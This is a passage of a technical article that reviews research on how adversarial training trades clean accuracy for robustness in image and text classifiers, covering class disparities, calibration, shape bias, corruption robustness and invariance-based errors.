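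$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

The first feature is strong and, with $p=0.95$, matches the label 95% of the time. The others are weak. Each follows a normal distribution whose mean is slightly above or below zero, depending on the class, so with $\eta=0.03$ its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But with $d=10{,}000$, the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts its mean three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average therefore matches the label 99.9% of the time, and a model trained in the ordinary way will rely on this average.

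An attacker with a budget of $2\eta$, or 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 or the reverse. The average of the weak features is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same budget hardly affects the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1.

A cleverer classifier cannot escape this, as the following steps show for $p=0.95$:

1. In unaltered data, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 5% of examples, and the weak ones are right.
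2. After the attack, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 95% of examples, and the strong one is right.
3. An attacked example of this kind looks exactly like an unaltered one from the other class, so the classifier has to treat both in the same way. Suppose it follows the strong feature in a share $q$ of such conflicts.
4. It then gets $0.05q$ of all unaltered examples wrong and $0.95q$ of all attacked examples right. Each point of clean accuracy that it gives up buys 19 points of robust accuracy.
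5. In the other 5% of attacked examples, all the features point to the wrong class. To get these right, the classifier would have to answer against all its evidence, which would cost 19 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy.

The best exchange available is therefore the one in step 4. In general, a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

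With $p=0.95$, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both. More training data would not remove this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built from the exact probabilities.

The loss from 99% to 95% is small because the strong feature predicts the label so well. With $p=0.99$, the same formula would allow 99% accuracy on both clean and adversarial inputs. For real images, the size of any unavoidable loss therefore depends on how well a classifier could do using only the features that an attacker cannot reverse.

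Tsipras and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with almost no relation to the label, while adversarial training used only pixels whose correlation with the label was above a threshold set by the perturbation budget. Ordinary training on just the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. This shows that weak features contribute to both accuracy and vulnerability in one real task, but a linear classifier has few ways to become robust other than ignoring such features.

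### The distance between real classes

Yang and colleagues reply that real image classes do not overlap like those in the artificial task. They measured the distance from every training image to the nearest training image of another class, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. The smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.212, almost seven times the budget of 0.031 (8/255). On SVHN it was 0.094, after they removed three mislabelled or very noisy images. On Restricted ImageNet it was 0.180, against a budget of 0.005, excluding a few duplicates and noisy images.

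They then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists if images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. It assigns each image $x$ to the class with the nearest member:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\ \mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big)$$

where $\mathcal X^{(i)}$ contains every possible image of class $i$. An attack with budget $\epsilon$ leaves the picture within $\epsilon$ of its own class and at least $2r-\epsilon$ from any other, so the answer stays correct for any budget below $r$. If the CIFAR-10 measurement held for all possible images, an attacked picture would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

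Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances in a dataset do not prove separation for all possible images. For example, suppose 50,000 examples are drawn from the artificial task with the values above. Even the closest two from opposite classes would probably differ by more than 4 in some feature, about 70 times the attacker's budget. They would be this far apart only because 10,000 noisy features give them many chances to differ. The data would therefore pass the separation test easily, even though no classifier can do well on both measures for new examples.

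Yang and colleagues also object that the proof for the artificial task requires a budget at least as large as the distance between the class averages, while the usual image budgets are far smaller than the distances they measured. But the proof uses the distance between averages in a single feature, whereas they measured the largest pixel difference between two individual pictures. Two classes of photographs could have very similar averages in most pixels and still pass the separation test. The objection does show that the result for the artificial task is not a proof about images, and anyone who claims that the loss is inevitable for images still has to show it.

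Even if a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from the available examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of artificial tasks. In each task, one fragile feature always gives the right label, so a simple linear classifier can learn to be 100% accurate on clean data. The robust features also determine the label, but through a rule that differs from task to task. A classifier that used the right rule would have 100% robust accuracy, but any method that learns from a sample averages less than 51% across the tasks, barely better than guessing between two classes. Real images are probably easier to learn from because they have regularities that a network can exploit, but the proof shows that separation between classes doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust classifier.

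Another difficulty is that, in the human test by Bartoldson and colleagues, a change of 8/255 sometimes altered what a CIFAR-10 picture showed. No photograph of another class in the dataset is that close to the original, but some pictures that people would assign to another class evidently are. Separation between the photographs in a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee separation between everything that people would call a cat and everything they would call a dog.

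### Too little training data

The strongest evidence in Yang and colleagues' paper is how their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network performed on its training data. It correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images but only 83.5% of unaltered test images. Under attack, it correctly classified 93.5% of training images and 43.5% of test images. The network combined accuracy and robustness on the 50,000 training images but not on new ones, and the usual remedy for that is more training images.

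Yang and colleagues reduced memorization on SVHN by adding dropout to both ordinary and TRADES training. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. With it, the clean accuracy loss fell from 4.0 to 2.6 points and robust accuracy rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both improved, the loss on this dataset was not a fixed consequence of making the model robust.

Additional training examples can lower accuracy even when their labels are correct. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) explain this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, using a linear model with three weights. If the true weights are (1, 0, 1), for instance, the right answer is always $x_1+x_3$. When several sets of weights fit the data, training produces the one with the smallest sum of squares.

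- **One example.** From the input (0, 0, 1) with answer 1, training learns the weights (0, 0, 1). The first weight is wrong and the others are right.
- **An added example.** The input (1, 1, 0) also has the answer 1. Training now learns (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has improved, but the second has become wrong.
- **A third example.** The input (0, 1, 0) with answer 0 leaves (1, 0, 1) as the only solution, and all errors disappear.

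Whether the second example helps depends on how much each feature varies in ordinary use. If both features have a mean of zero, and the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, adding the example raises the average squared error from 1 to 2.75. Adversarial examples can act like this second example. They carry correct information, but until there is enough data to determine the answer everywhere, they change the network's predictions where the answer is still undetermined, sometimes for the worse.

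Raghunathan and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on different numbers of labelled images. The gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank with more images, and they suggest that it would disappear with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues report the opposite trend, in which adversarial training improves clean accuracy when there are few images and reduces it when there are many. Both could be right if the loss first grows and then shrinks, or if the outcome depends on the budget and network. Neither paper could settle the question with real CIFAR-10 photographs, because the training set has only 50,000.

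Synthetic images have since made much larger training sets possible, and the results at least partly support Raghunathan and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' networks, trained with TRADES on the original 50,000 images, had clean accuracies of 84 to 86% and robust accuracies below 50%. A network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained only on synthetic images reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy. Their network with 79 million weights, trained on a mixture of synthetic and real images, reached 93.11% and 71.59%. Compared with that network, a larger one trained on more images had clean accuracy 0.6 points higher and robust accuracy 2.1 points higher.

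The later networks were also larger, and Bartoldson and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, which is harder than the PGD test Yang and colleagues used. The improvement on both measures is too large to be just a trade of one accuracy for the other. But it does not prove that the gap to ordinary training would close with unlimited data. Ordinary networks also benefit from more images, so testing that prediction would require training an ordinary network at each dataset size.

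### Boundaries pushed too far

Some of the loss of clean accuracy may come from making the network more resistant than the attack budget requires. An image's margin is its distance from the nearest decision boundary, where the network's prediction changes. Resisting an attack with a budget of 8/255 requires a margin just above 8/255, and a larger margin brings no further benefit under that attack.

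Suppose a picture of a dog and one of a cat are 24/255 apart. A boundary anywhere between 8/255 and 16/255 from the dog protects both from changes smaller than 8/255. If training pushes the boundary to 20/255 from the dog, the dog has more protection than it needs, but a change of just over 4/255 can make the model label the cat as a dog. The model will also misclassify new pictures of cats that fall slightly on the dog's side of the boundary, even without an attack.

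Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training unnecessarily increases the margin, the distance from an example to the decision boundary, along certain adversarial directions. They report that correcting this notably improved clean accuracy without lowering robustness. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also finds excessive margins, but describes them as only part of the cause of the lost clean accuracy.

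Results from Yang and colleagues fit this explanation, although they studied the smoothness of the network's output, not its margins. On Restricted ImageNet, raising $\beta$, the weight of the TRADES penalty on changed outputs, from 3 to 6 halved the network's sensitivity to small changes and lowered clean accuracy from 90.8% to 88.9%. Robust accuracy did not improve in return, moving only from 82.3% to 82.1%. On CIFAR-10, however, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 3 improved both clean and robust accuracy.

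Excess margin cannot be the main reason for the poor clean accuracy of early robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.68% clean accuracy with standard TRADES and $\beta=5$, recovering most of the old loss through scale and better data. It is less clear how much correcting for excess margin would add to such a network. With hundreds of millions of training images, more of them lie near each decision boundary and constrain its position, so there may be less excess margin to remove.

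### What is impossible in principle

About 7% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images in the human test no longer showed their original class, so a classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of about 93% under those attacks. The ceiling near 90% in the scaling study also applies to robust accuracy. Neither limit requires a loss of clean accuracy, because the same classifier could still label every unaltered image correctly.

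Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy when the attack changes a picture so much that it resembles another class but the picture keeps its original label. The network then learns something false about the class that the picture now resembles. A smaller perturbation budget would make such pictures rarer. The problem comes from the choice of attack, so it is avoidable in principle.

The proof for the artificial task shows that the loss is unavoidable, but only for data in which the robust features give the wrong label for some examples that the fragile ones label correctly. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people make more mistakes than ordinary networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, the last few points of ordinary accuracy may depend on those features, and a robust network would lose those points however much data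 it had. Human vision therefore shows that a classifier can be robust and very accurate, but not that it can match the best ordinary network.

For CIFAR-10, this leaves at most about six points in dispute. The losses of ten points or more in the early comparisons were mostly due to the methods and data of the time, since later networks have avoided them at the same budget. A team with 50,000 images and no good source of synthetic ones can still realistically expect losses of that size. The problem was still open in April 2026, when *Robust Alignment* (2026) again addressed how to reconcile clean accuracy with robustness.

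## Changes that average accuracy hides

A retrained model can lose only a few points of clean accuracy and still behave quite differently from the original. For example, most of the loss may fall on two or three classes, and software that uses the model's probabilities may need new thresholds. Some changes, such as higher accuracy on noisy pictures, help certain users.

### Unequal losses between classes

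Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once with PGD at 8/255. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so class size cannot explain differences in error between classes. The table shows the two classes with the highest error in the ordinary network and the two with the lowest.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, robust | Increase in points | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
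|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 17.3% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 33.6% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 59.2% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 65.7% |

The robust network's average clean error was 15.5%, but it misclassified more than a third of cat images. The cat class also gained the least robustness from adversarial training.

However, the errors for cars and cats both roughly tripled. Adversarial training may multiply the errors of most classes by a similar factor, which lowers accuracy on the difficult classes by far more points. This is only a rough rule, because the error for ships less than doubled, but the original model's error on each class still gives a useful first guess at where retraining will do the most damage.

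Xu and colleagues used an artificial task to examine whether the gap is simply a by-product of lower average accuracy. The task has two classes, one more spread out than the other. A one-dimensional version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. The compact class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier only has to choose a threshold between them.

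| Classifier | Best threshold | Error, compact class | Error, spread-out class | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Robust to shifts of up to 1 | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |

The attacker can move an example of the compact class by a full standard deviation of that class, but an example of the spread-out class by only half of its class's standard deviation. Protecting the compact class therefore prevents more errors, so the best threshold moves toward the spread-out class. The average error on unaltered examples rises by less than two points, but the gap between the two classes' error rates grows from 7 points to almost 18.

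In this example the easy class gains clean accuracy, but all four CIFAR-10 classes in the table lost some. The mechanism can explain a widening gap between classes, but the overall loss of clean accuracy must have other causes.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) describes the same disparity across different datasets, network designs and training schedules. It partly attributes the disparity to the network confusing classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs. In its experiments, giving the weak classes more weight in training lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

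*GF-Score* (2026) reports that later research confirms the vulnerable classes are not random, so retraining with another seed is unlikely to help. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network has an average clean error of 6.3%, less than half that of Xu and colleagues' network. Its losses in percentage points are probably smaller, but the average does not show how those losses are distributed across classes.

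*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) measures the disparity between classes in two ways. The first is the robust accuracy of the worst class. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, which makes this measure too noisy, so the paper reports the worst tenth of the classes instead. The second is the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes divided by the average. This ratio is zero for a model with 20% robust accuracy in every class, so it should be reported with the average.

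Few people would want this change for its own sake. Whether it matters depends on which classes lose accuracy. For a system that reads traffic signs, a large drop on stop signs could be unacceptable even if average accuracy barely changed.

### Lower confidence

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same design. They measured the average probability each network assigned to its right answers and to its wrong ones. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks assigned high probabilities in both cases, while robust networks assigned lower probabilities in both.

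Lower confidence on mistakes helps only if confidence on correct answers stays higher. On unaltered CIFAR images, Grabinski and colleagues found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in robust and ordinary networks. On ImageNet, the ordinary network did better. The robust networks had a clear advantage under PGD, where ordinary CIFAR networks were more confident when wrong than when right. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes instead of following gradients, the two kinds again did about equally well. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust networks overfit to the type of attack used in training.

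The evidence on calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, is weaker. Grabinski and colleagues report average errors of 0.67 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and 0.19 for robust ones. By the usual formula, a network with about 95% accuracy could have an error of 0.67 only if its confidence were far below its accuracy, but these networks were overconfident, so the figures probably come from a different calculation.

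*Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?* (2025) repeats the comparison with similar ImageNet networks. The average calibration error was 27.2 points for the ordinary networks and 8.8 for the robust ones, which agrees with Grabinski and colleagues. But with a more diverse set of networks, adversarial training made calibration worse. The choice of ordinary networks may explain the reversal, since a group of ordinary ResNets elsewhere in the study had an average error of only 4.0 points, less than half that of the robust networks.

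Adversarially trained networks are also usually less confident than their accuracy justifies. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) shows this by subtracting confidence from accuracy and keeping the sign, which distinguishes under-confidence from over-confidence. Even after an attack designed to raise confidence, only a few of the CIFAR-10 networks and half of the ImageNet networks became over-confident.

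Adversarially trained networks can be under-confident on the unattacked images they normally receive, probably because they learn their probabilities from attacked ones. Suppose a network classifies 50% of a group of images correctly under attack and 80% correctly without it. Training on the attacked versions rewards a confidence of about 50%. If the network's average confidence on the unattacked versions is below 80%, it is under-confident on them.

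This matters for software that passes every answer below a fixed confidence, say 90%, to a person. After retraining, that person will probably receive many more cases, including many that the model got right. Lowering the threshold can bring the number back down. But on unaltered inputs, the team should not expect reviewers to catch more of the model's mistakes than before for the same amount of work. The lower confidence is most useful where gradient-based attacks are a real danger and a confident wrong answer would do harm.

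Adversarial training can also raise a model's confidence. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes text classifiers that became extremely over-confident after certain kinds of adversarial training. Such a model can seem robust because its probabilities are so close to 100% that an attack gets little guidance on which words to change. Rescaling the class scores corrects the over-confidence without changing any answers, but it significantly lowered these models' measured robustness. Anyone testing a retrained text classifier should therefore repeat the attack after this correction. The correction worked less well on extremely under-confident models, so passing the second test does not prove that the robustness is real.

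### Reliance on other features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that are predictive but fragile. People cannot see or interpret these patterns, and a small alteration can reverse them. Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust features, and tested the idea by training on pictures with apparently wrong labels:

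1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a class at random, such as cat.
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat". To a person it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network only on such images, then test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

The visible content of these pictures is unrelated to their labels, so a network that learned only from it would do no better than guessing. But the new network also worked on the original kind of data, so it must have learned "cat" from the slight alterations, and the same patterns must occur in real photographs of cats. In a harder version, the new label followed a fixed rule based on the true class. The network could still learn the fragile features, even though the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

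Ilyas and colleagues also made the opposite kind of dataset, which kept mainly the features that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on it, without any attacks, produced a robust network. Together, the results from the two datasets are strong evidence that adversarial training changes which features a network uses.

Networks can classify images using information that people overlook. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, removed everything except the finest detail from ImageNet pictures, which left images that looked almost blank. A network trained and tested on these images was still more than 50% accurate across 1,000 classes. Adversarial training stops a network from using some of this information.

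*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that the theory does not cover every adversarial example. Some may use no predictive feature of the data and instead exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. If so, training could remove those blind spots without making the network ignore anything useful, whereas removing a fragile feature also removes the accuracy it provided.

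#### Gradients that look like pictures

The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which small changes would affect the answer most. It usually looks like noise for an ordinary network, but for a robust network it often shows recognizable outlines of the object, which appeals to users who need to explain a model's answers.

Yin and colleagues suggest that these outlines may look meaningful to people only because the gradients are dominated by coarse patterns, which change slowly across the picture. They separated attack alterations into coarse and fine patterns. Alterations computed against an ordinary network contained much more fine detail than natural images do, while those computed against a robust network had about the same mixture as natural images. Other researchers deliberately favour coarse patterns to make pictures of what a network has learned easier to read. A clear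 outline is therefore weak evidence that the network recognizes the object as a person would. Covering the highlighted area and checking whether the network's answer changes is a better test.

#### Shape and texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tests whether a network relies on shape or texture by using pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. People identify this picture as a cat, while ordinary image networks classify it as an elephant.

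*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) reports that adversarial training reduces networks' preference for texture. Zhang and Zhu tested networks on pictures with altered textures and on pictures cut into patches and shuffled, which destroys the overall shape but keeps most of the texture. They also compared maps of the image areas that influenced each answer.

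*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also describes robust ImageNet networks as more shape-biased. Surprisingly, though, their hidden neurons were generalists that detected simple features, with no strong preference for either shape or texture. The network as a whole can evidently favour shape without many neurons that specialize in it.

A preference for shape may help a model recognise drawings, repainted objects or objects made of unusual materials, but it is a disadvantage when texture distinguishes the classes, as in identifying fabrics or examining tissue samples.

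### Noise, fog and new tasks

Yin and colleagues tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels.

| Images | Ordinary network | Robust network | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 87.3% | −9.0 |
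| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | +23.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | +15.0 |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | +12.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | +9.4 |
| Snow | 85.1% | 82.6% | −2.5 |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | −5.3 |
| Changed brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | −7.9 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | −17.3 |
| Average of all 15 kinds | 77.3% | 81.0% | +3.7 |

The robust network was more accurate than the ordinary network on eight kinds of damage and less accurate on seven. It trailed by nine points on undamaged images, and fog was the only kind of damage that widened this gap. Relative to its own clean accuracy, it withstood the contrast changes slightly better than the ordinary network.

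Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on the strongest contrast changes from 85.7% to 55.3%. The ordinary network in that experiment was more accurate at this highest severity than Yin and colleagues' ordinary network was on average across all five severity levels, so ordinary networks vary a lot on this test.

The overall result depends on how the 15 kinds of damage are combined. Average accuracy improved, but mean corruption error, the standard summary score, worsened from 100 to 108. This score is the average, across all kinds of damage, of the new network's error divided by the ordinary network's error. Fog has a large effect on it because the error there rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7. For someone who expects one particular condition, the row for that condition is more useful than either summary.

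Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of coarse and fine detail. Noise mostly damages fine detail and blur removes it, so a network that relies less on fine detail loses less accuracy. Fog and reduced contrast alter the broad differences between light and dark, on which the adversarially trained network relies more. When the researchers added only the coarsest noise, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one, but the adversarially trained network did far better with fine noise.

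Yin and colleagues' explanation fails in one of their tests. They trained a network on noise with the same mixture of coarse and fine patterns as fog, which should have improved its accuracy in fog. Its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. They suspect that coarse information is harder for a network to ignore because natural images contain so much of it.

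*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports more favourable results: with a suitable perturbation budget, adversarial training improved both accuracy and calibration on damaged images. The best budget for this purpose may differ from the one that security requires. A team mainly concerned about poor cameras or compressed video can try several small budgets and may lose little clean accuracy. The results of Yin and colleagues are a reason to test fog separately before accepting a retrained model for a vehicle that has to drive in it.

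#### Further training on another task

Many teams start with a network trained on ImageNet and train it further on their own task. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compares robust and ordinary starting networks on 12 classification tasks and on finding objects in pictures and tracing their outlines. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones despite lower accuracy on ImageNet itself, so that lower accuracy is a poor reason to reject a robust network as a starting point.

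The results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, are much worse. CLIP can classify pictures from a new dataset without further training by comparing each picture with a short description of every class. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) compares the original model with adversarially fine-tuned versions. All of them use a vision transformer, unlike the networks in most of the older studies. One fine-tuning method, TeCoA, trains the image part of the model to match attacked pictures with the right class description. Another, FARE, keeps that part's output on attacked pictures close to the original model's output on clean ones. The attack was 10-step PGD at only 1/255.

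| Dataset | Clean, original | Clean, FARE | Clean, TeCoA | Robust, original | Robust, FARE | Robust, TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (general objects) | 85.7% | 81.0% | 71.7% | 14.7% | 50.7% | 55.5% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 58.5% | 52.4% | 36.7% | 1.1% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| OxfordPets (pet breeds) | 87.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 1.0% | 31.1% | 38.4% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6% | 21.9% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 10.7% | 12.0% |
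| Food101 (dishes) | 83.9% | 55.3% | 30.0% | 0.7% | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| Average of all nine datasets | 59.6% | 46.6% | 33.9% | 2.4% | 17.8% | 21.1% |

FARE reduced clean accuracy by 13 points on average, but the loss ranged from less than 5 points on general objects to almost 29 on food. With TeCoA, clean accuracy on food fell by 54 points, while robust accuracy rose by only 13. The losses differed between whole subjects, not just between classes as on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the fine-tuning images resembled some datasets more than others.

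CLIP received no further training on these nine datasets, whereas the networks in the 2020 comparison trained on examples from each new task. Further training may let a network recover distinctions that adversarial training had weakened. Robust features can therefore be a good basis for learning a new task even if the adversarially trained model does badly on it before further training. Anyone who uses a model like CLIP without further training should test it on every subject it has to handle.

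### Too little sensitivity to real changes

A network trained to keep its answer when pixels change may also keep it when the right answer has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the resulting errors invariance-based adversarial examples. An attacker creates one by making a small alteration that changes what people see but not the model's answer.

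They tested this on handwritten digits from MNIST. For each digit, their program searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, then moved the original toward it as far as the budget allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the pictures, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At a budget of 0.4 of the pixel range, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the manual ones succeeded.

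Tramèr and colleagues measured how often each network agreed with people on the pictures that people now saw as a different digit. At a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed on 33% of them, and a network trained with PGD at that budget agreed on none. The percentages suggest that this test used only about 21 pictures, and the ordinary network also failed on most of them. But in a wider comparison too, networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network.

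A mathematical guarantee of robustness does not prevent such errors. One network provably kept the correct original label on 87% of test images under any alteration up to 0.4. On the hand-altered pictures, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof was correct, but it assumed that alterations up to that size never change the right label.

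Such a network can still do well on ordinary test images because a dataset may contain features that are too robust. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task, which the following numbers simplify:

- **True content.** One feature is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the right answer.
- **Side effect of data collection.** Another feature is 1 or −1. Its sign matches the right answer in 99% of the cleaned-up dataset, but in only 50.5% of all possible inputs.
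- **Attack.** A budget of 0.6 can reverse the sign of the true content but not that of the other feature.

Adversarial training at this budget favours the feature that the attacker cannot reverse. The resulting classifier is 99% accurate on the dataset, with or without an attack, but its prediction stays the same when the true content changes. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels plays a similar role for the digit 8 in MNIST.

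The usual budgets for colour photographs are much smaller than 0.3 or 0.4, so the problem should be less severe there. But a few of the CIFAR-10 pictures in Bartoldson and colleagues' human test no longer belonged to their original class after changes of 8/255, and Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on the same dataset.

Insensitivity can also extend far beyond the budget used in training. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes a method that gradually changes one picture toward another while keeping the network's confidence in the first class nearly constant. In robust networks, high-confidence regions covered much of the space between a picture and pairs of unrelated ones. The method also finds such blind spots in ordinary networks, so the failure is not unique to adversarial training.

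#### Synonyms and antonyms

An attacker can look for the same weakness in text by using a dictionary to find opposites. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) replace one word with its opposite and check whether the model keeps its answer. If it does, they call the example obstinate. For instance, a model that correctly judges that "How do I gain weight?" and "What is the best way to gain weight?" mean the same thing should change its answer when "gain" becomes "lose" in one of them.

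The table compares ordinary training with A2T, which trains on computed synonym attacks, and SAFER, which replaces words with random synonyms during training. It shows how often each attack succeeded against two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks, so lower numbers are better. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions are duplicates.

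| Model and task | Antonyms, ordinary | Antonyms, A2T | Antonyms, SAFER | Synonyms, ordinary | Synonyms, A2T | Synonyms, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 57.5% | 56.5% | 63.3% | 36.6% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 55.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% | 30.9% | 19.8% | 10.0% |
| BERT, QQP | 44.9% | 36.3% | 50.1% | 21.2% | 14.7% | 4.8% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 40.5% | 42.4% | 46.1% | 18.9% | 13.0% | 4.9% |

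Chen and colleagues conclude that training against synonym attacks makes models more vulnerable to antonyms. Their figures support this for SAFER, where antonym attacks succeeded 5 to 11 points more often in all four comparisons. But SAFER is not strictly adversarial training, because it does not compute attacks against the current weights. With A2T, which is much closer to adversarial training, the antonym attack succeeded slightly more often in two comparisons and less often in the other two. A2T may not have trained the models hard enough against synonyms for the side effect to appear.

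Swapping in an antonym does not always change the right answer, so some of the attacks counted as successful were not errors by the model. Adding or removing "not" produced the same trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. The evidence for excessive insensitivity is therefore stronger for digits than for language.

Users may want a model to ignore some changes in its input, such as dirt on a camera lens or a writer's choice between two synonyms. But they need it to respond to small details that change the meaning, such as a decimal point or the word "not". Where such details matter, the test set should include pairs of inputs that differ only in one of them and have different right answers. Ordinary robustness tests cannot detect when a model wrongly ignores a detail, because they count every unchanged answer as a success.

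### Comparing activations before and after retraining

Comparing activations, the values inside the network, before and after retraining might show how it produced these changes. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues did this for their cancer-detection network by giving the same attacked image to the old and new versions. Because they had retrained only the last layers, they drew the 770 neurons of those layers as a graph. They coloured each neuron by its impact, which is its output minus the sum of its weighted inputs.

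Retraining changed the first of these layers considerably and the hidden layer less. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues also counted how many active connections to the output layer had changed for each of 1,000 stored adversarial examples. This count had a correlation of 0.756 with how reliably the network had learned the example.

This shows that the retrained layers process the stored examples differently, but not that they have become robust. New attacks on the retrained network still succeeded easily. The impact values have a different scale for each input, so the colours in two graphs can't be compared directly. The comparison also had no control network given extra training on clean images.

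Larger comparisons rely on similarity scores such as CKA, which can give conflicting results. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tests whether two networks ignore the same changes to an image. On CIFAR-10, CKA was high for almost all pairs of networks, even when they did not ignore the same changes. The paper's own score showed clearer differences, with adversarially trained networks overlapping considerably more in the changes they ignored than ordinary networks did. The amount of overlap depended on the training method and the network design.

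*Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) compares how networks represent an image together with slightly altered copies of it. As the training budget grew, the representations in different network designs became more alike, while those in different layers of a single network became less alike. The paper also compares a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, and finds that which one differs more between layers may depend on whether the score is based on whole datasets or on small changes around each image. A result for one design and one score may therefore not hold for another.

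Klabunde and colleagues used four similarity scores for this reason. Two compare the overall arrangement of the images, while another measures whether each image still has the same nearest neighbours. A team retraining an image-search model would learn more from the neighbour score, because a change of neighbours directly changes the search results.

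## Limiting unwanted change during retraining

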